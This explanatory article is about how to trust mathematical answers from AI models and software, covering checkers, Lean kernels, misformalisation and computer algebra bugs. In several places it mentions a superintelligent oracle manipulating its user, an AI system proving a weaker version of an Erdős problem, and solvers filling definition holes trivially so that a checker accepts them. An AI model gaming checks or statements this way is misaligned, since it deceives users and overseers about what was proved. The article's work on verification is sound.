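# Robust mathematical oracles: how to trust the mathematical answers of an AI system

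## What a mathematical oracle is and what it means to trust one

A mathematical oracle is a component that answers mathematical questions from a person or a larger AI system. It can be a program that manipulates formulas, a solver that searches for values meeting a list of constraints, a theorem prover, or a language model such as Claude or GPT. Whoever asks usually cannot work out the answer alone in a reasonable time, so they need some way to trust the reply without comparing it with their own answer.

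Suppose a user asks whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, which it is not. The component might wrongly reply "yes". It might misread the input as 2⁶⁷⁻¹ and reply "no, it is divisible by 2", which is true of 2⁶⁶ but false of the odd number the user typed, so the "no" is right only by accident. Or it might reply only "no", which is correct, but the number has 21 digits, and a user with pencil and paper has no practical way to tell that reply from a guess. If the reply were "no, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287", the same user could check it by multiplying the two factors.

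Mathematicians met all of these failures in the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 papers that one of its models had written. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean (a language in which a machine can check proofs), a sign error has since forced the retraction of three of them. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Later that month the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it, so outsiders could not tell whether it was correct.

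### Sarma and Hay's two meanings of "oracle"

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, proposed treating mathematics software as an oracle in the AI safety sense. They distinguished an "Oracle AI" from a "domain-specific oracle". An Oracle AI is a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Some researchers hoped to build one before anybody had worked out how to give an autonomous AI the right values, because it would affect the world only through its user. Others replied that such a capable system could manipulate the user. A domain-specific oracle is a module that a larger AI system queries for tasks in one domain. A mathematical oracle is a domain-specific oracle for mathematics, and Sarma and Hay cared about its faults mainly because a more capable system around it might exploit them.

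Sarma and Hay chose the computer algebra system, software for symbolic calculation such as Mathematica or Maple, as their model case. It already behaves like an oracle, since the user types a question, reads the result and types the next one. Researchers had also documented specific defects in it, so people could work on real problems without speculating about future machines. Sarma and Hay saw little reason to think that machine learning would absorb computer algebra, and they assumed that its architecture would stay stable for several decades.

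Sarma and Hay thought language-based question answering was less promising. The systems of the day were built so differently that an analysis of one would not apply to the others. IBM's original Watson predated the main advances in deep learning, the information panes in search engines relied on newer machine learning, and Wolfram|Alpha drew on a large curated store of structured data. Sarma and Hay also suspected that these products answered questions in ordinary language mostly because consumers liked it, and that structured data could replace much of the language processing.

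Language models have made that judgement out of date. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, compares two machine-checkable proofs. People spent roughly 20 work-years on the 500,000-line proof of the Kepler conjecture, while Anthropic's AI-generated proof of Fermat's Last Theorem reached 13 million lines in 11 days. Then, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

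The worry behind the judgement has held up better than the forecast. People certified that proof by running checkers on Claude's output, without analysing Claude itself, and for that purpose it made no difference how the model worked inside.

### Correct, reliable, verifiable

*Correctness* is a property of a single answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) defines it using a condition φ(x), which describes the legitimate inputs x, and a condition ψ(x, y), which describes how an output y must relate to its input. The output y is correct for x if ψ(x, y) holds. For factoring, φ(x) would be "x is a composite whole number" and ψ(x, y) would be "y divides x, and 1 < y < x". For an oracle, ψ must also express what the user meant. The component that read 2⁶⁷ − 1 as 2⁶⁶ satisfied a different ψ from the one the user meant.

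The *reliability* of a component is the share of questions, from a stated population, that it answers correctly. It depends heavily on the population. Only about one in 45 whole numbers of around twenty digits is prime, so a program that always answers "composite" is right about 98% of the time on random numbers of that size, but it is wrong on every prime.

An answer is *verifiable* for a particular user if they can find out, with the tools and time available to them, whether it is correct. A wrong answer can also be verifiable, in which case the user can find out that it is wrong.

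Each of these can hold without the others. A coin flip that comes up "composite" for 2⁶⁷ − 1 gives a correct answer, but the coin is unreliable and looking at it does not verify the answer. The always-"composite" program is reliable on random numbers but wrong on 2⁶¹ − 1, which is prime. A program that guesses pairs of factors at random is nearly always wrong, but a user can check each guess with one multiplication. If the program were fast enough, it would still be useful, because the user could let it run until a guess was correct.

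Tools can change what is verifiable without changing the answer. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof on November 10 by examining whether about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose argument.

### What a checker does for an unreliable component

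A checker is a program or person that accepts or rejects an answer the component has produced. It is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer, or accepts one with at most a stated probability. It is *complete* if it accepts every right answer that comes with a proper justification. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

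Many checkers in practical use, including human referees and language models that grade other models' work, come with no guarantee of soundness. For these the useful quantity is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. An error goes unnoticed, as *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out, only if the program produces a wrong output and the checker then misses it as well. If r is the component's reliability and f the false acceptance rate, the share of all questions that end in an accepted wrong answer is

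(1 − r) × f.

The user sees only the accepted answers and wants to know how many of them are wrong. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the component is right 90% of the time, about 0.55% of the accepted answers are wrong (0.005 out of 0.905). If it is right only 10% of the time, perhaps because the questions are harder, the figure is 31% (0.045 out of 0.145). So a false acceptance rate is of little use unless one also knows how often the component is wrong. The exception is f = 0, when every accepted answer is right and an unreliable component only wastes time.

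A *silent error* is a wrong answer that arrives with no sign of failure. Sarma and Hay gave examples from equation solving and integration in computer algebra. Engineers can sometimes make a silent error visible without removing its cause, so that users know not to rely on the result. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a version of Lean's proof checker with a hardened memory allocator, which makes the program stop on corrupted memory when it might otherwise have returned a wrong verdict.

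The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an accepted answer to be right. For the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, it contains the user's multiplication and reading of the question. The program that found the factors isn't in it, however complicated or badly written it is. Much of the engineering of mathematical oracles goes into shrinking the trusted base, or at least into knowing what is in it.

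### What would settle the question

How much checking an answer needs depends on what sort of thing was missing when the user asked.

| What the user wants | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A number | How many primes are there below 1,000? (168) | A second computation, preferably by another method |
| A formula | An antiderivative of x·eˣ. ((x − 1)·eˣ) | Differentiating it and comparing, with attention to where each step is valid |
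| An object with a required property | A proper factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 | Testing the property on the object |
| A claim about all cases | n² + n is even for every whole number n. | A proof, or one exception |
| A claim that nothing exists | No positive whole numbers a and b satisfy a² = 2b². | A proof, an exhaustive search if the candidates are finite in number, or one such pair to refute it |

The last two rows are logically equivalent, because "no x has property P" means "every x lacks P". They are listed separately because a component that has searched and found nothing can easily report that nothing exists without having proved it.

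A single object is usually easier to confirm than a claim about all cases, because the object takes one test, whereas the claim needs an argument that covers every case, often infinitely many. The Jacobian conjecture has drawn both attempted proofs and a counterexample. It concerns polynomial maps F, which send n complex numbers to n complex numbers by polynomial formulas, and the Jacobian determinant det DF, which measures how F stretches space near each point. The conjecture, as stated in Tao's (2026) *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, is that every such map whose det DF is a nonzero constant has an inverse that is also polynomial. Mathematicians as eminent as Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner proposed proofs, but every one contained a subtle error, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

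In July 2026 Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5, found a map in three dimensions that refutes the conjecture. Its formula fit in a single post on X. To confirm a counterexample of this kind, one expands the determinant to check that it is a nonzero constant, then evaluates F at two different points to check that they have the same image, which means F has no inverse.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Tao's count for a generic map of degree seven, in which the three polynomials have 360 coefficients in total and the required cancellation imposes 1,329 equations on them. Brute force is therefore very unlikely to have found the map. But a hard search does not make the check harder, and *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) verifies every identity behind a whole family of such maps in exact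 rational arithmetic. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, where computations have confirmed it only for polynomials up to degree 100.

Four months later, the same mathematician, Alpöge, had to defend a claim about all cases. The claim was the Riemann Hypothesis, which holds that all of the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. One zero off the line would have refuted it. According to Alpöge in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof would be far too long in print for any human to check.

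A request for an object can contain a claim about all cases. A user who asks for the *shortest* route through twenty cities can measure the route they get, but must rule out every other route to know that it is the shortest. Conversely, a theorem, once proved, can reduce a claim that something does not exist to a question about one object. To show that no one can draw a given network flat without crossing lines, a program can return a small piece of the network, called a Kuratowski subgraph, that makes a flat drawing impossible. A simple checker can recognise that piece.

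### Computer algebra systems, proof assistants and kernels

A computer algebra system differentiates, integrates, solves equations, takes limits and simplifies expressions, as a physicist or an applied mathematician might do on paper. One of the earliest, Martinus Veltman's Schoonschip, did calculations in quantum field theory that contributed to the theory of electroweak unification. As Sarma and Hay stress, modern systems are large collections of algorithms behind a common interface, and two of those algorithms may treat the same expression differently, even though the systems appear to be single programs with one consistent meaning for every symbol. They normally give an answer without a proof.

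A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write statements and proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the best known. Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Proofs can cite a library of existing results, so nobody starts from those foundations each time. Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Proof assistants are well suited to claims about all cases, whereas computer algebra systems return specific answers to specific questions. Sarma and Hay describe how both were needed to prove that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. Isabelle could set up the proof by induction but was weak at algebra, while Maple could expand (n + 1)⁵ but could not do induction. Linking the two solved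 the problem but added Maple's expansion to the trusted base.

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof, and the other parts can be arbitrarily complex. Lean users rely heavily on tactics, which are programs that construct proofs automatically. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, nobody needs to trust a tactic, because it only produces a proof term that the kernel then checks. The same reasoning applies to a language model that writes Lean. If 999 of its 1,000 attempts at a proof are wrong, a sound kernel will accept only the one that is correct.

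That condition failed in July 2026, when a programming bug led Lean's kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who works on Lean, recommends that users also run checkers written by other people, in the hope that a bug in one checker will not be in another. Lean now ships with four kernels besides the official one.

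The log that Sutherland (2026) published as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows much of the trusted base for that proof. He confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile, that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the underlying Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte. Several kernels accepted the proof. These checks could not show that the formal statement expresses what Riemann meant. The Lean and Mathlib communities listed that as a separate criterion, which they could meet because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Most questions that users ask an oracle have no vetted formal statement.

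## Turning the user's question into an exact statement

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that does not express what the user's question meant. Even a perfect checker will accept a correct proof of a misformalisation, and the user will probably trust the result more than an unchecked guess.

### One restaurant bill

Suppose a user asks for the smallest number of people who can split a €109 bill equally so that nobody pays more than €10. The answer is 11, because ten people would owe €10.90 each and eleven owe about €9.91. In Lean the claim is

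`IsLeast {n : ℕ | 0 < n ∧ (109 : ℝ) / n ≤ 10} 11`

which means that 11 is the least of the whole numbers n (ℕ) that are greater than zero and for which 109 / n, calculated with real numbers (ℝ), is at most 10.

If the writer forgets the ℝ, Lean treats 109 / n as whole-number division, which rounds down. Ten people then owe €10 each, and the kernel will accept a proof that the answer is 10. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same mistake. Without a number type, 3/2 is 1 in Lean, so an attempt to formalise "3/2 = 1.5" can end in a proof that 3/2 = 1.

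If the writer keeps the ℝ but forgets the condition 0 < n, the answer becomes 0, because Lean defines division by zero to give 0. The share in a group of zero people is then €0, which is within the limit. Similar conventions make 2 − 3 equal 0 in the natural numbers and the square root of −1 equal 0 in the reals. These conventions do no harm as long as the hypotheses exclude the inputs where they apply. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, formalise a rule that recovers an unknown θ from a measurement y = φθ by computing y/φ. They have to add the hypothesis φ ≠ 0, because when φ is 0, y is also 0, and Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0 whatever θ is.

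A formal statement can also lack a hypothesis because the user didn't think to mention it. Suppose a user asks whether everybody pays less of an evenly split bill if one more person joins. Most people would say yes. But a formal statement about every bill b is false, since a voucher might bring the bill to €0, and then each share stays at €0. An oracle that disproves this statement will answer "no" to a user who was assuming b > 0.

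The order of "for every" and "there is" matters as well. For every bill there is a group large enough to bring the share down to €10, but reversing the order gives the false statement that there is one group size that does so for every bill. If the writer has also forgotten to exclude groups of zero, the false statement becomes provable, because the share in a group of zero is counted as €0 for any bill.

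The worst case is a set of hypotheses that contradict each other. Suppose the user asks whether, in the smallest group that meets the €10 limit, each person always pays more than €5. The answer is no, because one person can pay a €3 bill alone. A natural formalisation assumes that n is positive, that b/n ≤ 10, and that b/m ≤ 10 fails for every whole number m below n. One of those m is 0, and b/0 is defined as 0, which is at most 10. So no b and n satisfy the hypotheses, which makes the statement *vacuously true*, meaning that it holds whatever its conclusion is. The kernel will therefore accept a proof that each person pays more than €5, or even more than €1 million.

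Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found this mistake in a published collection of competition problems. One problem concerned an infinite periodic word whose smallest period is N, and the formal version required that no number below N be a period. But zero is below N and counts as a period, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. A prover could therefore derive a contradiction from the hypotheses and prove the statement without solving the problem.

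### How common the defects are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks, collections of formal problems that researchers use to measure theorem-proving programs. They sort the faults into errors in translating a problem into Lean, flaws in how a benchmark accepts proofs, and problems that appear later as Lean and its library change. Among translation faults, they separate omissions from distortions, such as a wrong number type or "x divides y" written as the fraction x/y. They say omissions make a problem easier, which is true when part of the conclusion is missing. A missing hypothesis instead makes the claim stronger and often false, as with the €0 bill.

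*Static checkers*, programs that inspect a statement without trying to prove it, found most of the candidates. When a checker finds a division, for example, it tries to show from the hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and reports the division only if it cannot. Over 13 versions of the five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all, the checkers produced 4,833 warnings. Many were false alarms, and on one benchmark a language model dismissed about a third of them.

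Only 398 findings came with machine-checkable proof of a defect. Half of these were axioms, claims that Lean accepts without proof and that a prover can cite. The 13 versions overlap, so none of these totals is an error rate.

For error rates one has to look at audits of single collections:

- *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found an error in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of school competition problems.
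- *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of research problems in Lean, reports at least 14 unfaithful statements in a fixed set of 100. Four were unprovable as written, three were weaker than intended, and seven were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty.
- Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months formalising the main results of 50 papers by hand. After their own expert review, audits by language models still revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50, which they fixed before release.

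The last figure is the most worrying for anyone building an oracle, because these were specialists working slowly on statements they cared about.

Such defects can raise or lower a benchmark score. Two provers had solved none of 20 problems with proven defects. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the problems by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Scores fell when the same team tested provers on a repaired version of a different benchmark, whose original statements had been too weak.

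Machines now write many formal statements, and the first test is whether Lean *compiles* them, meaning that it accepts them as well-formed. A statement can pass this test without expressing the original claim. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave 227 statements from university textbooks to an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and see the compiler's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, and 57.7% both compiled and satisfied two language models that compared each one with the original. Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that had compiled but been rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong. So at least 27% of the compiling translations did not express the textbook's claim.

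Access to error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average, but 22.1 of those points came from statements that failed the comparison of meaning. A model that edits code until the errors stop can easily change the theorem's meaning. In one case, a condition about loops became one that always holds.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which worked without tools. A later review by two models attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to errors in the translation. However, one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rate is unknown. Both models may also have trained on the textbooks, which are public.

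The same problem occurs outside Lean. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) used Z3, a program that decides whether a logical formula follows from others, to check individual reasoning steps. Of 50 translated steps that had passed, 46 were faithful to the original wording, three claimed more than the original, and one changed its meaning.

### When the question itself is faulty

Sometimes a formal statement is wrong because it faithfully translates a question that is itself wrong. *Formal Conjectures* classifies misformalisations by whether the source text is clear and accurate, leaves out a detail, or does not say what its author intended. Erdős Problem 978, which left out details, asks whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If one such power divides every value, the answer is trivially no,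 and Erdős obviously did not mean that case. Several attempts to formalise the problem led to a new wording excluding that case and those where k is a power of two.

Even published theorems have such gaps. Browning and colleagues found that in 7 of the 50 *Annals* papers, the theorem as printed was false without an unstated assumption, usually a trivial one. One bound contained the logarithm of a quantity ℓ and fails when ℓ = 1, because the logarithm is then zero. Mejari and colleagues found a subtler gap in a standard textbook on system identification. Its lemma on recovering noise from a filtered signal holds only with probability 1, though the wording may suggest that it holds for every possible noise sequence.

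Shen, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, tried to catch faulty questions before anyone answers them. Their procedure first removes stray instructions and language errors. It then splits the question into separate conditions and checks that each makes sense alone, that they don't contradict each other, and that together they give enough information to answer the question. A question about a square plot with an area of −325 square metres fails the first of these checks.

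The procedure was tested on 2,147 machine-generated questions, 848 of which experts had marked as faulty. With several models voting, about 90% of the questions it passed were sound, but it passed only about 63% of the sound ones. That is acceptable for cleaning a large dataset, but an oracle that used the procedure would send more than a third of sound questions back to the user. Silently repairing a faulty question is also risky, because the user may have been asking about the case that the repair excludes.

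### Testing a statement before trying to prove it

A common test is to translate the formal statement back into prose and compare the result with the question. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), the model that translates back sees only the Lean code, so it cannot copy from the textbook. A second model then decides whether the back-translation implies the original and vice versa. If both hold, the statement counts as faithful. If only the back-translation implies the original, the Lean statement is stronger and still counts as acceptable. This is reasonable for a proof, because proving the stronger statement also proves the original, but not for a disproof, because the user's claim may still be true when the stronger one is false.

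Back-translation takes only two model calls, and its prose output makes dropped conditions and swapped quantifiers visible. It is weaker where Lean's notation looks like ordinary mathematics. For example, translating 109 / n as "109 divided by n" omits the fact that Lean rounds the result. Showing one model the question and the Lean code side by side may work better. *claimcheck* (2026) cites an earlier comparison using F1, a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, in which the side-by-side method scored 0.85 and back-translation scored 0.65.

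Whichever method one uses, how far a rejection can be trusted depends on how good the translator is, just as how far an acceptance can be trusted depends on how reliable the component is. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that errs on 10% of faithful and 10% of unfaithful translations. They calculate that if 30% of all translations are unfaithful, 79% of the ones the judge rejects are unfaithful, but if only 1% are, that share falls to 8%.

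Testing small cases takes little effort and needs no judgement about wording. Putting n = 10 into the whole-number version of the bill shows that it accepts a share of €10.90. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a competition problem in which 997 points in the plane must produce at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first formal version did not require the points to be distinct, so placing all of them on one spot refuted it. Writers can also test a new definition by proving that it behaves as expected on familiar examples, and *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 such test statements. Testing small cases helps little when the objects are infinite or impossible to compute with. It also fails to catch a claim that is true but weaker than the user's, because such a claim passes every test.

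Proving easy consequences can catch that kind of weakness. If a formal statement is meant to express a known theorem, the theorem's known corollaries should follow from it. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) judges machine-written statements this way, using a set of auxiliary theorems. Somebody has to write those theorems correctly, and the test misses any fault that leaves them all provable. A new question may have no known consequences to test.

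A related test is to run an automatic prover on both the statement and its negation. *Formal Conjectures* does this regularly, and most of the statements proved or disproved this way turn out to be misformalised. The best-known case is disputed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that an AI system solved Erdős Problem 124 by exploiting a version weaker than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the system's proof did not use it.

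To rule out contradictory hypotheses, one can prove that they can all hold together, usually by giving an example that satisfies them. In the bill example, anyone who tried to find a suitable b and n would soon notice that every choice fails at m = 0. The static checkers instead try to derive a contradiction, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the hypotheses are consistent. An example is usually easy to find, but not always. A theorem about odd perfect numbers may be well stated even though nobody knows whether such a number exists. This test also doesn't check the conclusion.

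A more demanding procedure is to have two people or models formalise the question independently and then prove the two versions equivalent. Any fault in only one version will block the proof. Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for equivalence proofs for 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. They found one for 61.7% of the pairs, and for only about half of those that expressed the claim in different ways. The remaining pairs might still be equivalent, because many things besides a fault can block a proof.

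The method also fails when both versions contain the same mistake, which is likely if similar models wrote them. For example, both might forget the ℝ. Using an existing formalisation as the second version does not remove this risk, since *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found bugs in a benchmark's reference formalisations.

Finally, a person can read the statement and every definition it depends on. Only someone who knows what the user wanted can notice that the user was thinking of whole cents, or of a bill that is never zero. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that lists what such a person must read. It follows each reference in the theorem's statement, then each reference in the definitions it reaches. It skips the theorem's proof, because the kernel checks that. This cut the number of items to read by 94–99% on average in three projects consisting mostly of proofs, but by only 27% in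 a cryptography project consisting mostly of definitions. These figures are for the number of items, not the time needed to read them, and they are based on the assumption that the definitions in Lean's own library are right.

Reading takes the most work of these tests, and reviewers still make mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' random sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the cases. Two errors that the majority had missed were found only when a model checked the statements in Lean. Auditors can also see a fault that isn't there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list an exercise on linear maps as defective because its formal version omits the assumption of finite dimension, which they call essential. But the exercise follows from the fact that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, which holds in any dimension. The formal version is therefore true, and more general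 than the textbook's.

It makes sense to run the tests that take the least effort first and have the reader check only what passes them. The experience with the *Annals* papers suggests adding a check by models after that. Browning and colleagues asked models to look for subtle errors, try special cases and attempt simple disproofs, and people then judged every finding.

### When the solver supplies the answer

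The formal statement about the bill already contained the number 11, so whoever wrote it had to know the answer. An oracle usually has to leave a slot open for the answer, which the solver fills in and then proves correct. Lean's *Comparator*, a program that compares a submitted proof with a trusted statement, supports such slots, called "definition holes". In an example from its documentation, the solver must supply a whole number called `large`, such as 38, and prove that 37 < `large`.

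The documentation then gives an example of a flawed challenge, meant to determine whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The solver must fill in a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and prove that it holds exactly when the Riemann Hypothesis does. The intended entries are "True" and "False", but a solver can enter the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step, because every statement is equivalent to itself. The entry has the right type, the proof uses no forbidden axioms, and the kernel accepts it. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for every solution that fills a slot.

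*Formal Conjectures* avoids this problem for yes-or-no questions by stating the claim itself, with no slot, and letting the solver prove either the claim or its negation. Slots for numbers are harder to protect. A solver could fill the slot in the bill question with "the least n such that 109/n is at most 10", which Lean accepts as a whole number, but the user would learn nothing from it.

Requiring an answer in decimal digits would work for the bill, but not for a problem from the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad that asks for f(4, 1981), where f is defined by a recursion. The expected answer is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3, which has too many digits to write out. One benchmark avoided the difficulty by requiring only a proof of the recursion, which is a different problem. When the answer is a formula, there is no general definition of "simpler than the question", so a person or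 a model has to decide whether the slot holds an answer or a paraphrase of the question.

### What is left for a person to read

This moves the user's trust from whoever wrote the proof to whoever read the statement. The usual defence is that the statement is far shorter than the proof. Yanahama and Sannai give an example from a formal proof of Carleson's theorem, a deep result about Fourier series. The main theorem depends on 1,963 items in the project, but a reader needs to look at only five to know what it claims.

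It also helps if people vet the statement before anyone has a proof to defend. The *Formal Conjectures* collection already contained a formal version of the Jacobian conjecture when the counterexample appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit it. OpenAI likewise took its formal statement about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow from that collection, with only technical changes. Even so, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, September 2026) reported that the human review, which included comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim, was still unfinished.

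The reply is convincing where Lean's library already contains the necessary definitions, but often it does not. Browning and colleagues considered 207 *Annals* papers and formalised the main results of 50, mostly the easiest to state. They say that for large parts of geometry and number theory, it is often impossible at present even to write the theorems down in Lean. Someone who needs such a theorem must first write the missing definitions, which may leave a long text to read.

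Short statements can be hard to read, too. One translation in Zhang and colleagues' study was a one-line claim that every nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This is false in Lean, which defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but lacks the identity. Three reviewers graded the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

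## Wrong answers that computing systems give without warning

Even software that does no guessing can give a wrong answer to an exact question. A computer algebra system or numerical program can go wrong when it rearranges a formula, rounds a number, runs a routine that has a bug, or runs on a processor that miscalculates. The wrong output often looks just like a right one.

### Formulas that fail at special values

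Sarma and Hay describe a computer algebra system that returns x = 1 as a solution of an equation whose left side has no value at x = 1. An equation with this property is

(x² − 2x + 1) / (x − 1) = 0.

At x = 1 the left side is 0/0, so 1 is not a solution in ordinary mathematics, and neither is any other number. But the numerator equals (x − 1)², so the simplifier cancels a factor of x − 1 and passes x − 1 = 0 to the solver, which returns 1. Cancelling is valid for every x except 1, and the simplifier does not pass that exception to the solver.

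Under Lean's convention for division by zero, x = 1 would be a solution, but Lean applies that convention everywhere. In a computer algebra system, the treatment of 0/0 can depend on which module processes the expression first. In *Computer algebra and theorem proving*, Ballarin (1999) blames such unclear meanings on the design of the systems rather than on any difficulty in the mathematics.

Sarma and Hay's other example is the integral of xⁿ. Leaving out the constant, the general formula is

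∫ xⁿ dx = xⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1),

which holds for every n except −1. Substituting n = −1 into the result gives 1/0. A system that substitutes first has to integrate 1/x, and it returns ln x. Sarma and Hay call this the *specialisation problem*: evaluating an expression and substituting a value for one of its variables can give different results depending on which comes first.

Division by zero usually triggers an error message, so the user would probably notice this case. Other cases are silent. For two different positive whole numbers m and n, the integral of cos(mx)·cos(nx) from 0 to 2π is

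sin(2π(m − n)) / (2(m − n)) + sin(2π(m + n)) / (2(m + n)).

Both sines are 0, so a simplifier given only the assumption that m and n are positive whole numbers can reduce the whole formula to 0. If the user then sets m = n = 1, the answer is still 0 instead of the correct value, π, and no error appears because the division that would have caused it is gone.

*Certified Computer Algebra on top of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, by Kaliszyk and Wiedijk, describes a similar mistake in Maple, which gave two different values for the integral of exp(−(x − 1)²)/√x from 0 to infinity. When Maple derived a general formula with t in place of the 1 and then set t = 1, the result was about 0.41. When it integrated the original expression numerically, the result was about 1.97.

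A short estimate shows that 0.41 is wrong. Between 0 and 1, the numerator is at least 1/e, about 0.37, and the integral of 1/√x is 2. That interval alone therefore contributes more than 0.73, and the rest of the integral is positive. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk link the error to functions with several branches, such as the square root, and write that all major computer algebra systems make errors like this.

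A system can avoid such errors by attaching to every formula the conditions under which it holds. It would then give the integral of xⁿ as two cases, one for n ≠ −1 and one for n = −1. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk built a prototype that works this way. It simplifies √(x·x) to |x|, but it doesn't simplify x/x to 1, because x might be 0. Once the user enters the assumption x > 1, it simplifies the same two expressions to x and 1.

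The drawback is that conditions multiply. Even the equation ax = b has three cases: one solution if a ≠ 0, every number if a and b are both 0, and no solution if only a is 0. With a dozen symbols, the user could face hundreds of cases, most of them irrelevant. Some systems ask the user to settle each condition as it arises, but Kaliszyk and Wiedijk considered this a poor choice for a large system because it has too many rules. However, Ballarin showed that a small extension makes Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, sound enough for a prover to use without making it less efficient.

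### Two wrong values for one determinant

Even when the conditions are correct, a bug in the program can make the answer wrong. In *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013, later published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*), Durán, Pérez and Varona describe a bug that nearly misled their research. They were trying to extend a 1961 theorem that certain determinants, which are numbers computed from square tables of other numbers, are always positive. They conjectured that this also held for a wider class and searched by computer for a negative determinant in that class, which would have refuted the conjecture. They used only whole numbers, so rounding could not affect the results.

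One of them found apparent counterexamples using Mathematica. Another recomputed them in Maple, and by its results they were not counterexamples. The disagreement did not show which system was wrong, but Mathematica then also produced "counterexamples" to the 1961 theorem, which has a proof, and returned different outputs for the same input.

To isolate the bug, they filled a 14 × 14 table with random whole numbers between −99 and 99, multiplied the columns by powers of ten from 10¹²³ to 10¹⁴¹², and added a small random number to each entry. They then asked Mathematica for the same determinant twice:

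| Source | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Mathematica, first call | −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
| Mathematica, second call | −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ |
| Maple and Sage | 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶² |

Both of Mathematica's values are more than a million times too large. Both also have the wrong sign, and the search depended only on the sign. The bug affected versions from 8, released in November 2010, to 9.0.1, which was current when the bug was reported in October 2013. Versions 6 and 7 seemed to be free of it.

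Durán and colleagues complained that commercial systems hide their algorithms and known bugs. *Beyond the black box* (2016), an article about the open-source system SageMath, replies that open source is not a complete solution. Sage computed the trio's determinant correctly, but in January 2013 its developers had opened a ticket initially titled "determinant() of large integer matrices broken". Sage's users could at least read that ticket, inspect the code and choose a different algorithm.

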